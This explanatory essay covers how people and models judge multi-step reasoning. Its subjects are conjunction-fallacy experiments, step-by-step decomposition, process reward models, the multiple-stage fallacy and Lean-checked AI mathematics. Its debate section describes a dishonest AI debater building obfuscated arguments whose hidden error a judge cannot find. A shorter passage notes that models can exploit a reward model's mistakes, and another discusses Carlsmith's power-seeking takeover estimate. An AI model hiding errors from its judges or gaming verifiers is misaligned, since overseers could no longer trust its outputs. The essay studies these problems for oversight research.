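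Hertwig suspected that some participants had read "bank tellers and active feminists" as everyone who was either one or the other. In a study in Munich, separate groups of 30 students gave these average estimates for 1,000 women like Linda:

- 132 were "bank tellers".
- 337 were "bank tellers and active feminists".
- 125 were "bank tellers who are active in the feminist movement".

The error disappeared with the last wording, which is hard to read as "either". Almost a third of the students who judged the "and" version had also asked the experimenter which meaning was intended.

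Kahneman accepted that "and" could be ambiguous but doubted that his participants had misread it. He thought they had compared Linda with their picture of a typical feminist bank teller. The two agreed to test their claims together, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter, in what they called an adversarial collaboration. Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001) published the results in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*

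They made these predictions about whether the combined group would get a higher average estimate than "bank tellers" alone:

| Wording | Hertwig | Kahneman |
|---|---|---|
| "Bank tellers who are feminists" | No | No |
| "Bank tellers and are feminists" | No | Yes |

Kahneman also predicted an error with "feminist bank tellers", which doesn't contain the word "and" at all.

The first experiment had about 108 students per group. Each student estimated how many of 100 people like Linda fitted one of the descriptions, and also how many were high-school teachers. This extra category was a filler, included only to give participants something else to judge. Hertwig then proposed an experiment without fillers, with about 96 students per group. Kahneman proposed one with five fillers, in which about 40 students per group ranked all the categories before estimating them. These were the average estimates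 for Linda:

| Category | One filler | No filler | Five fillers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank tellers | 24.6 | 21.4 | 14.3 |
| Bank tellers and feminists | 39.9 | 30.4 | 26.4 |
| Bank tellers and are feminists | 40.2 | 21.8 | 22.8 |
| Bank tellers who are feminists | 34.6 | 23.1 | – |
| Feminist bank tellers | 32.3 | – | – |

With one filler, every combined category in the table had a significantly higher average than "bank tellers". Kahneman had correctly predicted this for "and are", but neither man had predicted it for "who are". Only the reversed wording, "feminists who are bank tellers", produced no significant error, with an average of 27.6.

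Without a filler, the results matched Hertwig's predictions. The error remained with "and" but disappeared with "and are" and "who are". With five fillers, it returned for "and are".

The results for James, the college dropout, were similar in the last two experiments, but the first experiment showed no error with any wording. Mellers and colleagues suspected that the filler, "unemployed", was responsible. Participants thought it fitted more people like James than "artists" did. Hertwig wanted to remove the fillers for this reason.

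### What they still disagreed about

Both men concluded that fillers made people compare categories, and that comparing made the error more likely. In the first experiment, about two thirds of participants gave two estimates that added up to 100, although nobody had told them to divide the people between the categories. The error was more common among these participants.

Kahneman thought that comparing categories led people to treat "feminist bank teller" as a single type of person. He expected someone who judged the category by itself to read the words more carefully and notice that "and are" narrowed the group. Hertwig pointed out that adding five fillers had lowered the estimate for bank tellers but barely changed the estimate for the category worded with "and are". An experimenter could therefore make the error appear or disappear by choosing different fillers.

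Hertwig's point fits the change from no filler to five, but not the change from none to one. One filler raised the "and are" estimate by 18 points and the bank-teller estimate by only 3. Kahneman's explanation fits that result better, but doesn't explain why five fillers hardly raised the "and are" estimate. Comparing the experiments directly is also risky, because they recruited students in different ways and the last one took place at another university.

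They also still disagreed about the word "and". Hertwig thought its ambiguity explained the results of the experiment without fillers. Kahneman saw no reason to believe that people had misread it there, since the clearer wording made no difference in the other two experiments. But Hertwig conceded that ambiguity was only one of several causes, and Kahneman conceded that people don't always rely on representativeness.

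Kahneman admitted that he had thought of his explanation after seeing the results, and proposed ways to test it. If people avoid the error by reading carefully, distracting them should bring it back, and having them read the categories aloud should reduce it.

The replication by Chandrashekar and colleagues tests the disputed wording more directly, with no fillers and more than 250 people in each group. For Linda, the average was 19.6 with "and are", almost the same as with "and" and about twice the figure for "bank tellers" alone. The clearer wording made almost no difference, which counts against Hertwig's view that people had misread "and". The Linda result also casts doubt on Kahneman's later explanation, because people judged each category alone and still made the error. It fits his original prediction better, but for James neither wording produced an error.

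### When seeing both statements helps

Asking for counts doesn't reliably prevent errors when people see only one statement, so seeing the alternatives together seems to matter too. Hertwig and Gigerenzer tested this with a problem that asks how many of the 2,000 words in four pages of a novel are seven-letter words ending in "ing", and how many are seven-letter words with "n" in sixth place. They used three groups of 31 people.

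| Average estimate | "ing" words | Words with "n" in sixth place |
|---|---|---|
| Separate groups judged each kind | 425 | 212 |
| The same people judged both kinds | 282 | 457 |

All the estimates are far too high for seven-letter words, but the averages were in the right order when people saw both questions. Even so, 26% of those people gave the higher estimate for "ing" words.

Joint evaluation reduced the error much less in the Linda problem when the question was about probability, because most untrained people noticed that all feminist bank tellers are bank tellers but didn't treat this as decisive. Tversky and Kahneman compare them to a young child who expects the amount of water to stay the same when someone pours it into a taller glass, but still says the taller glass holds more. The child knows the principle but doesn't realize it should overrule appearances.

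Joint evaluation exposes the error only if people see both the bare claim and the detailed one and treat the conjunction rule as decisive. Training can help people apply the rule. Truong (2022) replicated and extended a 1989 study by Agnoli and Krantz, in which people learned to use Venn diagrams and successfully applied the lesson to new problems.

More recent training is shorter. *Adieu Bias*, a study of such training with French speakers, reports that a brief explanation of the correct strategy can improve people's reasoning. Participants in these studies typically answer each problem twice, first on intuition and again after time to think, which can show whether training improves their first impressions or only helps them correct those impressions afterwards. In *Debiasing System 1*, Boissin, Caparos and colleagues (2022) used this method in four studies of conjunction and base-rate problems.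 They concluded that training favours logical intuitions over stereotypical ones, which would help a rater with little time.

*Boosting debiasing* notes that a sizeable group of people remain biased after one session of the training, and tests whether repeating it helps. Franiatte, De Neys and Boissin (2026), in *Can we train better medical intuition?*, consider similar training for health professionals, who often make judgements under time pressure and with too much information.

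Even people with statistical training need to see both claims to avoid the conjunction fallacy. Tversky and Kahneman found that training made no difference when people judged either the conjunction about Linda or its parts, but not both. A physician or judge usually has to assess one claim without a less detailed version to compare it with.

Raters often compare two answers, but this doesn't usually reveal inclusion either. If one solution has five steps and another has ten different ones, neither is a special case of the other. The same is true of an argument for an answer and an argument against it. To see the inclusion, a rater has to judge, for the *same* solution, both whether the answer is right and whether the answer and every step are right.

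### A possible question for raters

A rating form could ask for both judgements as counts:

> Of 100 solutions that seem as good to you as this one, how many have the right answer? How many have the right answer and every step right?

The second number can't be higher than the first, and the difference between them is the number of solutions that reach the right answer despite a mistake. For the full set of physics solutions that Yeadon and colleagues collected, the correct numbers would be 65 and 55.

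A stricter version would have the rater divide the 100 solutions into three groups:

| Group | Physics solutions, per 100 |
|---|---|
| Right answer, every step right | 55 |
| Right answer, at least one wrong step | 10 |
| Wrong answer | 35 |

A rater who fills in this form can't break the conjunction rule, because the number of right answers is the sum of the first two rows. Tversky and Kahneman note that dividing events into separate possibilities guarantees that the rule is obeyed, but often isn't practical. It should be manageable with only three groups. But obeying the rule then no longer shows that the rater understands it.

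The proposal is untested. None of the experiments on AI rationales in the earlier sections asked raters for these two counts, and there are several reasons to doubt that the benefit would be as large as in the health survey.

Raters might rarely break the conjunction rule, since the wording "the right answer and every step right" makes it fairly obvious that these solutions are a subset of those with the right answer. They could also obey the rule and still underestimate how the chance of an error compounds over many steps. For example, a rater might answer 85 for "the right answer" and 80 for "the right answer and every step right" when a twenty-step solution has only a 36% chance of being free of errors.

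Counting also might not protect the rater from a persuasive rationale, which could raise both numbers whether or not the answer was right. Figures for the model's past performance might help more. Hertwig and Gigerenzer cite studies in which lay people and experts applied Bayes' rule better when given the evidence as counts. A developer could tell raters, for example, that 665 of the last 935 answers with a fluent rationale were right. Raters would then not have to guess how often answers with fluent rationales are wrong.

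The wording "seem as good to you as this one" also matters. If the form asked instead about 100 solutions by the same model, a sensible rater might give the same numbers every time. Her ratings could then be well calibrated on average but useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. She needs to imagine solutions that have passed the same checks as this one, which may be harder than picturing 100 men in a survey.

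An experimenter could test whether asking for counts helps by using solutions whose answers and steps experts have already checked. Some raters would give percentages and others counts. Within each group, some would judge only the answer, and others would judge both the answer and the steps. If counting reduced violations of the conjunction rule from 65% to 25%, about 20 raters per group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If it reduced them from 20% to 10%, each group would need about 200 raters. It would be more important to measure how close the estimates were to the experts' results, and whether they were lower for flawed solutions than for sound ones.

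Counts might also help with compounding if the rater applied them one step at a time. If she started with 100 solutions and each step had a 5% chance of error, about 95 would still be free of errors after the first step, then 90, 86, 81 and 77 after the next four. She would be multiplying probabilities without having to think of it that way, but she would first need a good estimate of how often each step goes wrong.

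## Judging each step separately

A rater who counts how many of 100 solutions survive each step is using decomposition. She splits one hard judgement into several easier ones, makes each of them separately and combines the results by a rule. For a rationale, the procedure is:

1. Write down an overall estimate of the chance that every step is right.
2. Split the rationale into separate claims.
3. Judge how likely each claim is to be right, assuming that the earlier ones are.
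4. Multiply the results, as the chain rule requires.
5. Compare the product with the overall estimate, and look again at the steps that explain the difference.

### A ball on a ramp

Suppose a model has to work out how fast a solid ball is moving after it rolls from rest, without slipping, down a ramp one metre high. Its solution has six steps, and the rater gives each a probability:

| Step | Claim | Chance it is right, given the earlier steps |
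|---|---|---|
| 1 | The ball starts with potential energy mgh | 99% |
| 2 | Friction takes no energy away, because the ball doesn't slip | 97% |
| 3 | At the bottom, the energy is ½mv² + ½Iω² | 98% |
| 4 | For a solid ball, I = ½mr² | 60% |
| 5 | Rolling without slipping means ω = v/r | 99% |
| 6 | Therefore v = √(4gh/3), or about 3.6 metres per second | 98% |

She gives step 4 only 60% because she half remembers a different fraction. The product of the six figures is 55%, and their average is 92%. If her overall estimate was 85%, she probably let five solid steps make up for a doubtful one.

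The procedure also helps her decide which step to check first. Confirming step 4 in a textbook would raise the product to 91%, while confirming step 2 would raise it only to 56%. In fact, the textbook would give I = ⅖mr², which makes the correct speed about 3.7 metres per second. The coefficient she used, ½, is for a solid cylinder. Steps 5 and 6 are still right *given* step 4, so she shouldn't rate them lower because step 4 is wrong.

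### Product, minimum and average

Other rules for combining the scores can rank solutions quite differently. The table compares the ball solution with two others.

| Solution | Product | Minimum | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six steps, one of them at 60% | 55% | 60% | **92%** |
| Ten steps at 90% | 35% | **90%** | 90% |
| Two steps at 80% | **64%** | 80% | 80% |

Each rule ranks a different solution first. If the rater's figures are right, only the product gives the chance that every step is right. The minimum is an upper limit on that chance, and adding steps of equal quality does not change it. The average can be high despite a weak step if the other steps are strong.

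The product penalises long solutions, often rightly, but the penalty is too large if the scorer scores easy steps too low. Thirty lines of simple arithmetic scored at 98% each have a product of 55%, the same as the solution with the wrong formula. If each line is 99.9% likely to be right, the correct figure is 97%.

The way a scorer divides the text can cause the same problem. *Let's Verify Step by Step* treats each new line as a step, while *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) aims for about 16 pieces per solution, wherever the cuts fall. Splitting a 96% step in two should give two steps of about 98%, whose product is still about 96%. A scorer who gives each half 96% lowers the product to about 92% despite having no new reason for doubt.

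Some scores aren't meant as probabilities. In *Unmasking Reasoning Processes* (2026), human graders awarded up to seven points for the share of expected steps that a solution contained, and deducted up to one point for a serious error, more if it came earlier. If the ball solution matched five of six expected steps, it would get 5.8 points and lose 0.5 for its error. That score might be a fair grade for a student, but it would be a poor guide to whether to trust the answer.

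### Training a model on steps

Process supervision applies this idea to reward models by training them on whether each step is correct. The alternative, outcome supervision, uses only the final answer. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI trained reward models both ways, and calculated a solution's process score by multiplying the probabilities that each step was correct.

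To test the scores, they generated 1,860 solutions to each of 500 competition problems and used the reward model to pick one solution per problem. The chosen solution had the right answer 78.2% of the time with the product and 77.6% with the minimum, a difference of three problems. They noticed that the product was slightly biased against solutions with more steps. The two rules probably agree so closely because a step that appears wrong to the reward model gets a low score, which lowers both the product and the minimum.

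On recent science and mathematics exams, choosing solutions by process score gave the right answer 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the outcome-trained model and 61.3% for the most common answer. The two reward models learned from different sets of solutions, so the comparison is not entirely fair. Process supervision also did better in a smaller experiment that varied only the type of supervision. Uesato and colleagues had earlier found little difference between the two types on primary-school mathematics, where there may be less room for improvement.

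Lightman and colleagues also found that their largest process reward model was slightly biased toward rating steps as correct. Multiplying the step probabilities magnifies this bias. If a model assigns a 97% probability to steps that are right 95% of the time, its score for a twenty-step solution is 54% instead of 36%. The score can still rank solutions of similar length well, but it isn't an accurate probability that a solution is correct.

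Their human labellers stopped at the first wrong step. This saves effort, because if each step has a 5% chance of error, a labeller will read an average of 13 steps in a 20-step solution. It also avoids having to judge the steps that follow an error. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) points out that after a wrong step, a solution can follow the right method with the wrong numbers, or reach the right numbers by a wrong method, and it is unclear which of these to call correct.

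For this reason, *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) labels the whole solution up to each point, so every point after an error is also labeled wrong. A reward model trained on these labels estimates the chance that an error has occurred so far. For the ball solution, the chances that everything so far is right would be 99%, 96%, 94%, 56%, 56% and 55%. The last figure is already the product of the chances for the individual steps, so multiplying all six figures would wrongly give 15%.

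### Finding the first wrong step

Judging steps separately helps only if the person or model judging them can recognise a bad one. People can do this well when solutions are short, as Lim and colleagues' participants did with plain step-by-step reasoning. *Let's Verify Step by Step* used only labellers who matched the researchers' labels at least 75% of the time on 30 test questions. The labellers also knew the correct final answer, which most raters don't.

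Researchers test models in a similar way. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) uses ProcessBench, a set of model-written solutions to mathematics problems from primary-school to olympiad level. The model being tested must find the first wrong step in each solution or report that there isn't one. According to *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025), the researchers who built ProcessBench found that existing process reward models usually did poorly on problems harder than those they had trained on. These models did worse than ordinary language models prompted to criticise each step.

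*BioPRM* (2026) tests a reward model that checks laboratory protocols. The model found 70.3% of the wrong steps, and 85.0% of the steps it flagged were wrong. It flagged only 1.6% of correct steps. It follows that about 11.5% of all steps were wrong, and that a step the model passes has a 3.8% chance of being wrong.

If it passes every step of a ten-step protocol and errors are independent, the chance that the protocol has no errors rises from 30% to 68%. About a third of the protocols that pass would still contain a mistake. These figures come from a constructed benchmark, and real mistakes may be harder to find.

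Models can be especially likely to miss errors in their own work. *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025) trained a model to criticise each step as it wrote. At first it marked 11% of its steps as wrong, when about 20% were. Rewarding it for accurate criticism raised the share of complete solutions it marked as wrong from 4% to 21%, although 29% were wrong. GPT-5-mini supplied the correct labels for individual steps, so the step figures depend on another model's judgement.

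A correct verdict doesn't show that a judge found the error. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) had AI judges compare pairs of answers and explain their choices. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the same answer as people but gave a flawed critique in 26.1% of cases, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in 33.6%. A critique counted as flawed if it differed too much from a human one, so some may have made valid points that the humans missed. Asking a judge to name the wrong step is still a much better test than asking whether a solution is good.

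### When multiplying gives too low a number

Decomposition can also make a claim look less likely than it is. In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination, and gave him about a 50% chance at each. Multiplying these gives 1.6%, which Silver rounded to 2%. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk, used this example in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*. After Trump had passed four stages, Silver's method implied a 25% chance that he would pass the other two, while prediction markets gave him 74%.

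Yudkowsky's main objection is that one must multiply *conditional* probabilities. A candidate who has passed four stages is probably stronger than he seemed at the start, so his estimated chance of passing the fifth should be above 50%.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that the candidate is strong and passes each stage 90% of the time, and an 80% chance that he is weak and passes each stage 40% of the time. His chance of passing any given stage, judged in advance, is 50%. But his chance of passing all six is 11%, about seven times Silver's figure. If he passes the first four, his chance of passing the last two is 72%, close to the markets' figure for Trump.

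This shows how much the overall probability can change when passing one stage is evidence about the next, but it doesn't prove that Silver's original forecast was unreasonable. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* allows that a low probability might have been fair at the time, and a single surprising result can't settle the question. *the multi stage fallacy and the 10 lock problem* (2016) suggests that this dependence between stages may help explain why people seem not to multiply probabilities along a chain. If they assume that success at one stage makes success at the next more likely, some of their apparent overestimates may be reasonable.

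Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) applies the method to a much less certain question. Carlsmith estimated the chance of a particular kind of catastrophe by 2070 from six claims, each conditional on the ones before it:

| Claim | Probability |
|---|---|
| Building highly capable AI systems that plan and act strategically becomes feasible | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and use them | 80% |
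| It is much harder to build ones that don't seek power in unintended ways than ones that do but still seem attractive to use | 40% |
| Some of these systems seek power in ways that do enormous damage | 65% |
| This grows until humanity permanently loses power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5%. Carlsmith asked for conditional probabilities, so he avoided the mistake in the Silver example, at least in form. But the result is very sensitive to the inputs. Adding ten percentage points to each of the first five figures and raising the last to 99% gives 13%. Carlsmith later raised his estimate to more than 10%.

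Reviewers' own probabilities gave totals from well below 1% to more than 75%. Nate Soares, whose total was at the top of that range, argues that people are reluctant to give extreme probabilities, so one can make almost any claim seem unlikely by dividing it into enough parts. Someone who never goes above 90% can't give six claims a joint probability above 53%. To reach 77%, a reviewer would have to average about 96% per claim.

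The other common mistake is to treat a stage as necessary when there is another way to reach the same result. Carlsmith's six claims describe one route to catastrophe, so the product of their probabilities leaves out any others. Similarly, the 55% for the ball solution is the chance that every step is right, but a flawed solution can still reach the right answer.

Yudkowsky's closing advice to avoid this style of reasoning altogether seems too strong, because the chain rule is correct and people who don't multiply usually judge the conclusion too likely. The objections are better taken as instructions for using the method. The rater should imagine that the earlier steps were right before she judges the next, use 99.9% when a step is that likely, and ask whether the conclusion needs every step. If the product is still far below her overall estimate, she should re-examine both.

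### Listing the ways to fail

The rater could also work from the other side and ask how likely the solution is to be *wrong*. Her answer will then depend on how she describes the possible mistakes. According to support theory, which Tversky and Koehler proposed in 1994, people judge the probability of a description of an event, not of the event itself. If s(A) is how much support a person finds for description A, and B is the alternative, then

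judged probability of A = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

People usually find more support for an event when its description mentions the separate forms it can take. Tversky and Koehler asked Stanford students about the cause of a randomly chosen death in the United States. The average estimate for "natural causes" was 58%. When students instead judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, the estimates added up to 73%.

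If the rater estimates the chance that the physics solution contains an error, she might say 15%. If she separately estimates the chances of a wrong formula, an algebra slip, a wrong unit and a misread question, her estimates might add up to 26%. The list could have reminded her of real risks, in which case the higher figure is better. But it could also have drawn her attention to very unlikely mistakes, and people rarely give a listed possibility a probability as low as 0.1%.

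The estimates for causes of death show both effects. More than 90% of deaths in the United States are from natural causes, so judging those causes separately brought their total closer to the truth. But judging the unnatural causes separately also raised their total, which was already too high, and the two totals together came to more than 100%.

*disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* describes how this can mislead a reader. An author can make an event seem unlikely by listing many things that must all happen and slightly underestimating the probability of each, or make it seem likely by listing many ways it could happen and slightly overestimating each. For example, ten mutually exclusive routes at 1% each add up to 10%, but at 2% each they add up to 20%.

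A rater can partly protect herself by estimating the chance of success and the chance of failure separately. If the probabilities she gives a solution's steps multiply to 55% and her list of possible mistakes adds up to 26%, the total is 19 points short of 100%, so at least one estimate needs revising. Estimates that add up to 100% could still be wrong, because she might have overlooked the same mistake in both.

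### Arguments with an error nobody can find

Sometimes every step looks sound and the conclusion is still wrong. In well-known "proofs" that 1 = 2, one line of ordinary-looking algebra divides by zero. A reader who can't find the error still knows there is one, because the conclusion is absurd. With an unfamiliar physics problem, she can't tell from the conclusion that a step is wrong.

Elizabeth Barnes and Paul Christiano encountered this problem in 2020 while testing debate, a method in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a person decides between them. The debaters split a large claim into smaller ones until they reach one that the judge can check. *Debate update* describes tests with human debaters in which a dishonest debater could often produce an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. Barnes and Christiano called this an obfuscated argument. The honest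 debater might be sure that the conclusion was false, but couldn't show the judge which step to reject.

Suppose an argument has 100 steps, and the judge can't find anything wrong with any of them, so she gives each 99%. The product is 37%. Multiplying stops her from accepting the argument just because each step looks good. But she would also give 37% to a sound argument of the same length, so multiplying doesn't help her tell a sound argument from one with an error she missed.

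Barnes and Christiano had no solution at the time. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) proposes different rules. One system, the prover, divides the claim into smaller ones, and the other, the estimator, gives each a probability. The prover can then challenge an estimate as too high or too low. The estimator can lower its probabilities without having to find the flaw.

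They prove that an honest debater can win under these rules with about as much computing power as its opponent. The proof requires the main claim to be stable, meaning that small errors in the probabilities of the smaller claims don't change the verdict. A long derivation may not meet this condition if everything in it depends on each line. The result is a theorem about idealised debaters, not an experiment with human judges, and researchers still disagree about how far it solves the original problem.

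### Machine-checked proof

In mathematics, a computer program can sometimes check the steps exactly by applying a fixed rule. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes the result as "checked rather than predicted" and contrasts it with the output of a process reward model, which only predicts whether a step is right. Another model can learn to exploit the process reward model's mistakes.

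Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical proofs in this form. Its checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier results and the basic axioms. Apart from the small risk of a bug in the checker, each accepted step is almost certain to be correct, so a proof of 10,000 steps is about as reliable as one of ten. This holds only if the proof doesn't use Lean's "sorry" keyword, which marks an unproved gap, or add axioms of its own.

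Lean can't check whether the formal statement means what the author intended. For example, subtraction of natural numbers in Lean gives 2 − 3 = 0, because there are no negative natural numbers. Someone who forgets this can prove a theorem that looks like the one they wanted but says something different. So a person who knows the subject has to read the definitions and the final statement, but not the proof.

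Lean also can't check whether a formal proof matches the written one. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, illustrate this with the true claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They wrote a false proof that factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the original equals 1. When they asked GPT-6 Astra to turn this argument into Lean, it found the correct factors and returned a valid proof. A reader who knew only that Lean had accepted the "translation" might wrongly conclude that the written argument was sound.

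Bastounis and colleagues found a similar mismatch in a much more important case. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that a model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, and published both a paper and a Lean proof. One result in the paper bounds a quantity using four extra derivatives of a function, but the closest Lean result is weaker because it needs five. Another part of the Lean proof uses a different argument from the paper's.

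They don't claim the paper is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. So even if the theorem is proven, a mathematician who wants to reuse a result from the paper still has to check that result by hand.

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can guarantee a faithful translation of every mathematical text, because ordinary mathematical writing is ambiguous. People can still check particular translations. *Unit* (2026), which describes a new proof checker, suggests writing the informal proof in enough detail for a reader to compare it with the formal one step by step. This is another form of decomposition, in which the reader judges whether each informal step means the same as its formal counterpart.

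On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by the same unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. The release, announced in OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, included Lean versions of the proofs for about 42% of the main results, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). For the rest, readers have to judge the written steps themselves. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be right or fixable, but thinks some of the proofs without a Lean version will contain errors, possibly serious ones.

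OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts the day after releasing them. A single sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems* reports that the company also revised 14 others. The withdrawn and revised manuscripts make up 2.4% of the total, but that isn't an estimate of the error rate, because it counts only the mistakes found so far.

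A mathematician deciding how much to trust one of the unchecked proofs would also want to know how often the model writes a convincing proof that fails. The model attempted roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Sutherland has asked OpenAI to also publish the problems the model couldn't solve.
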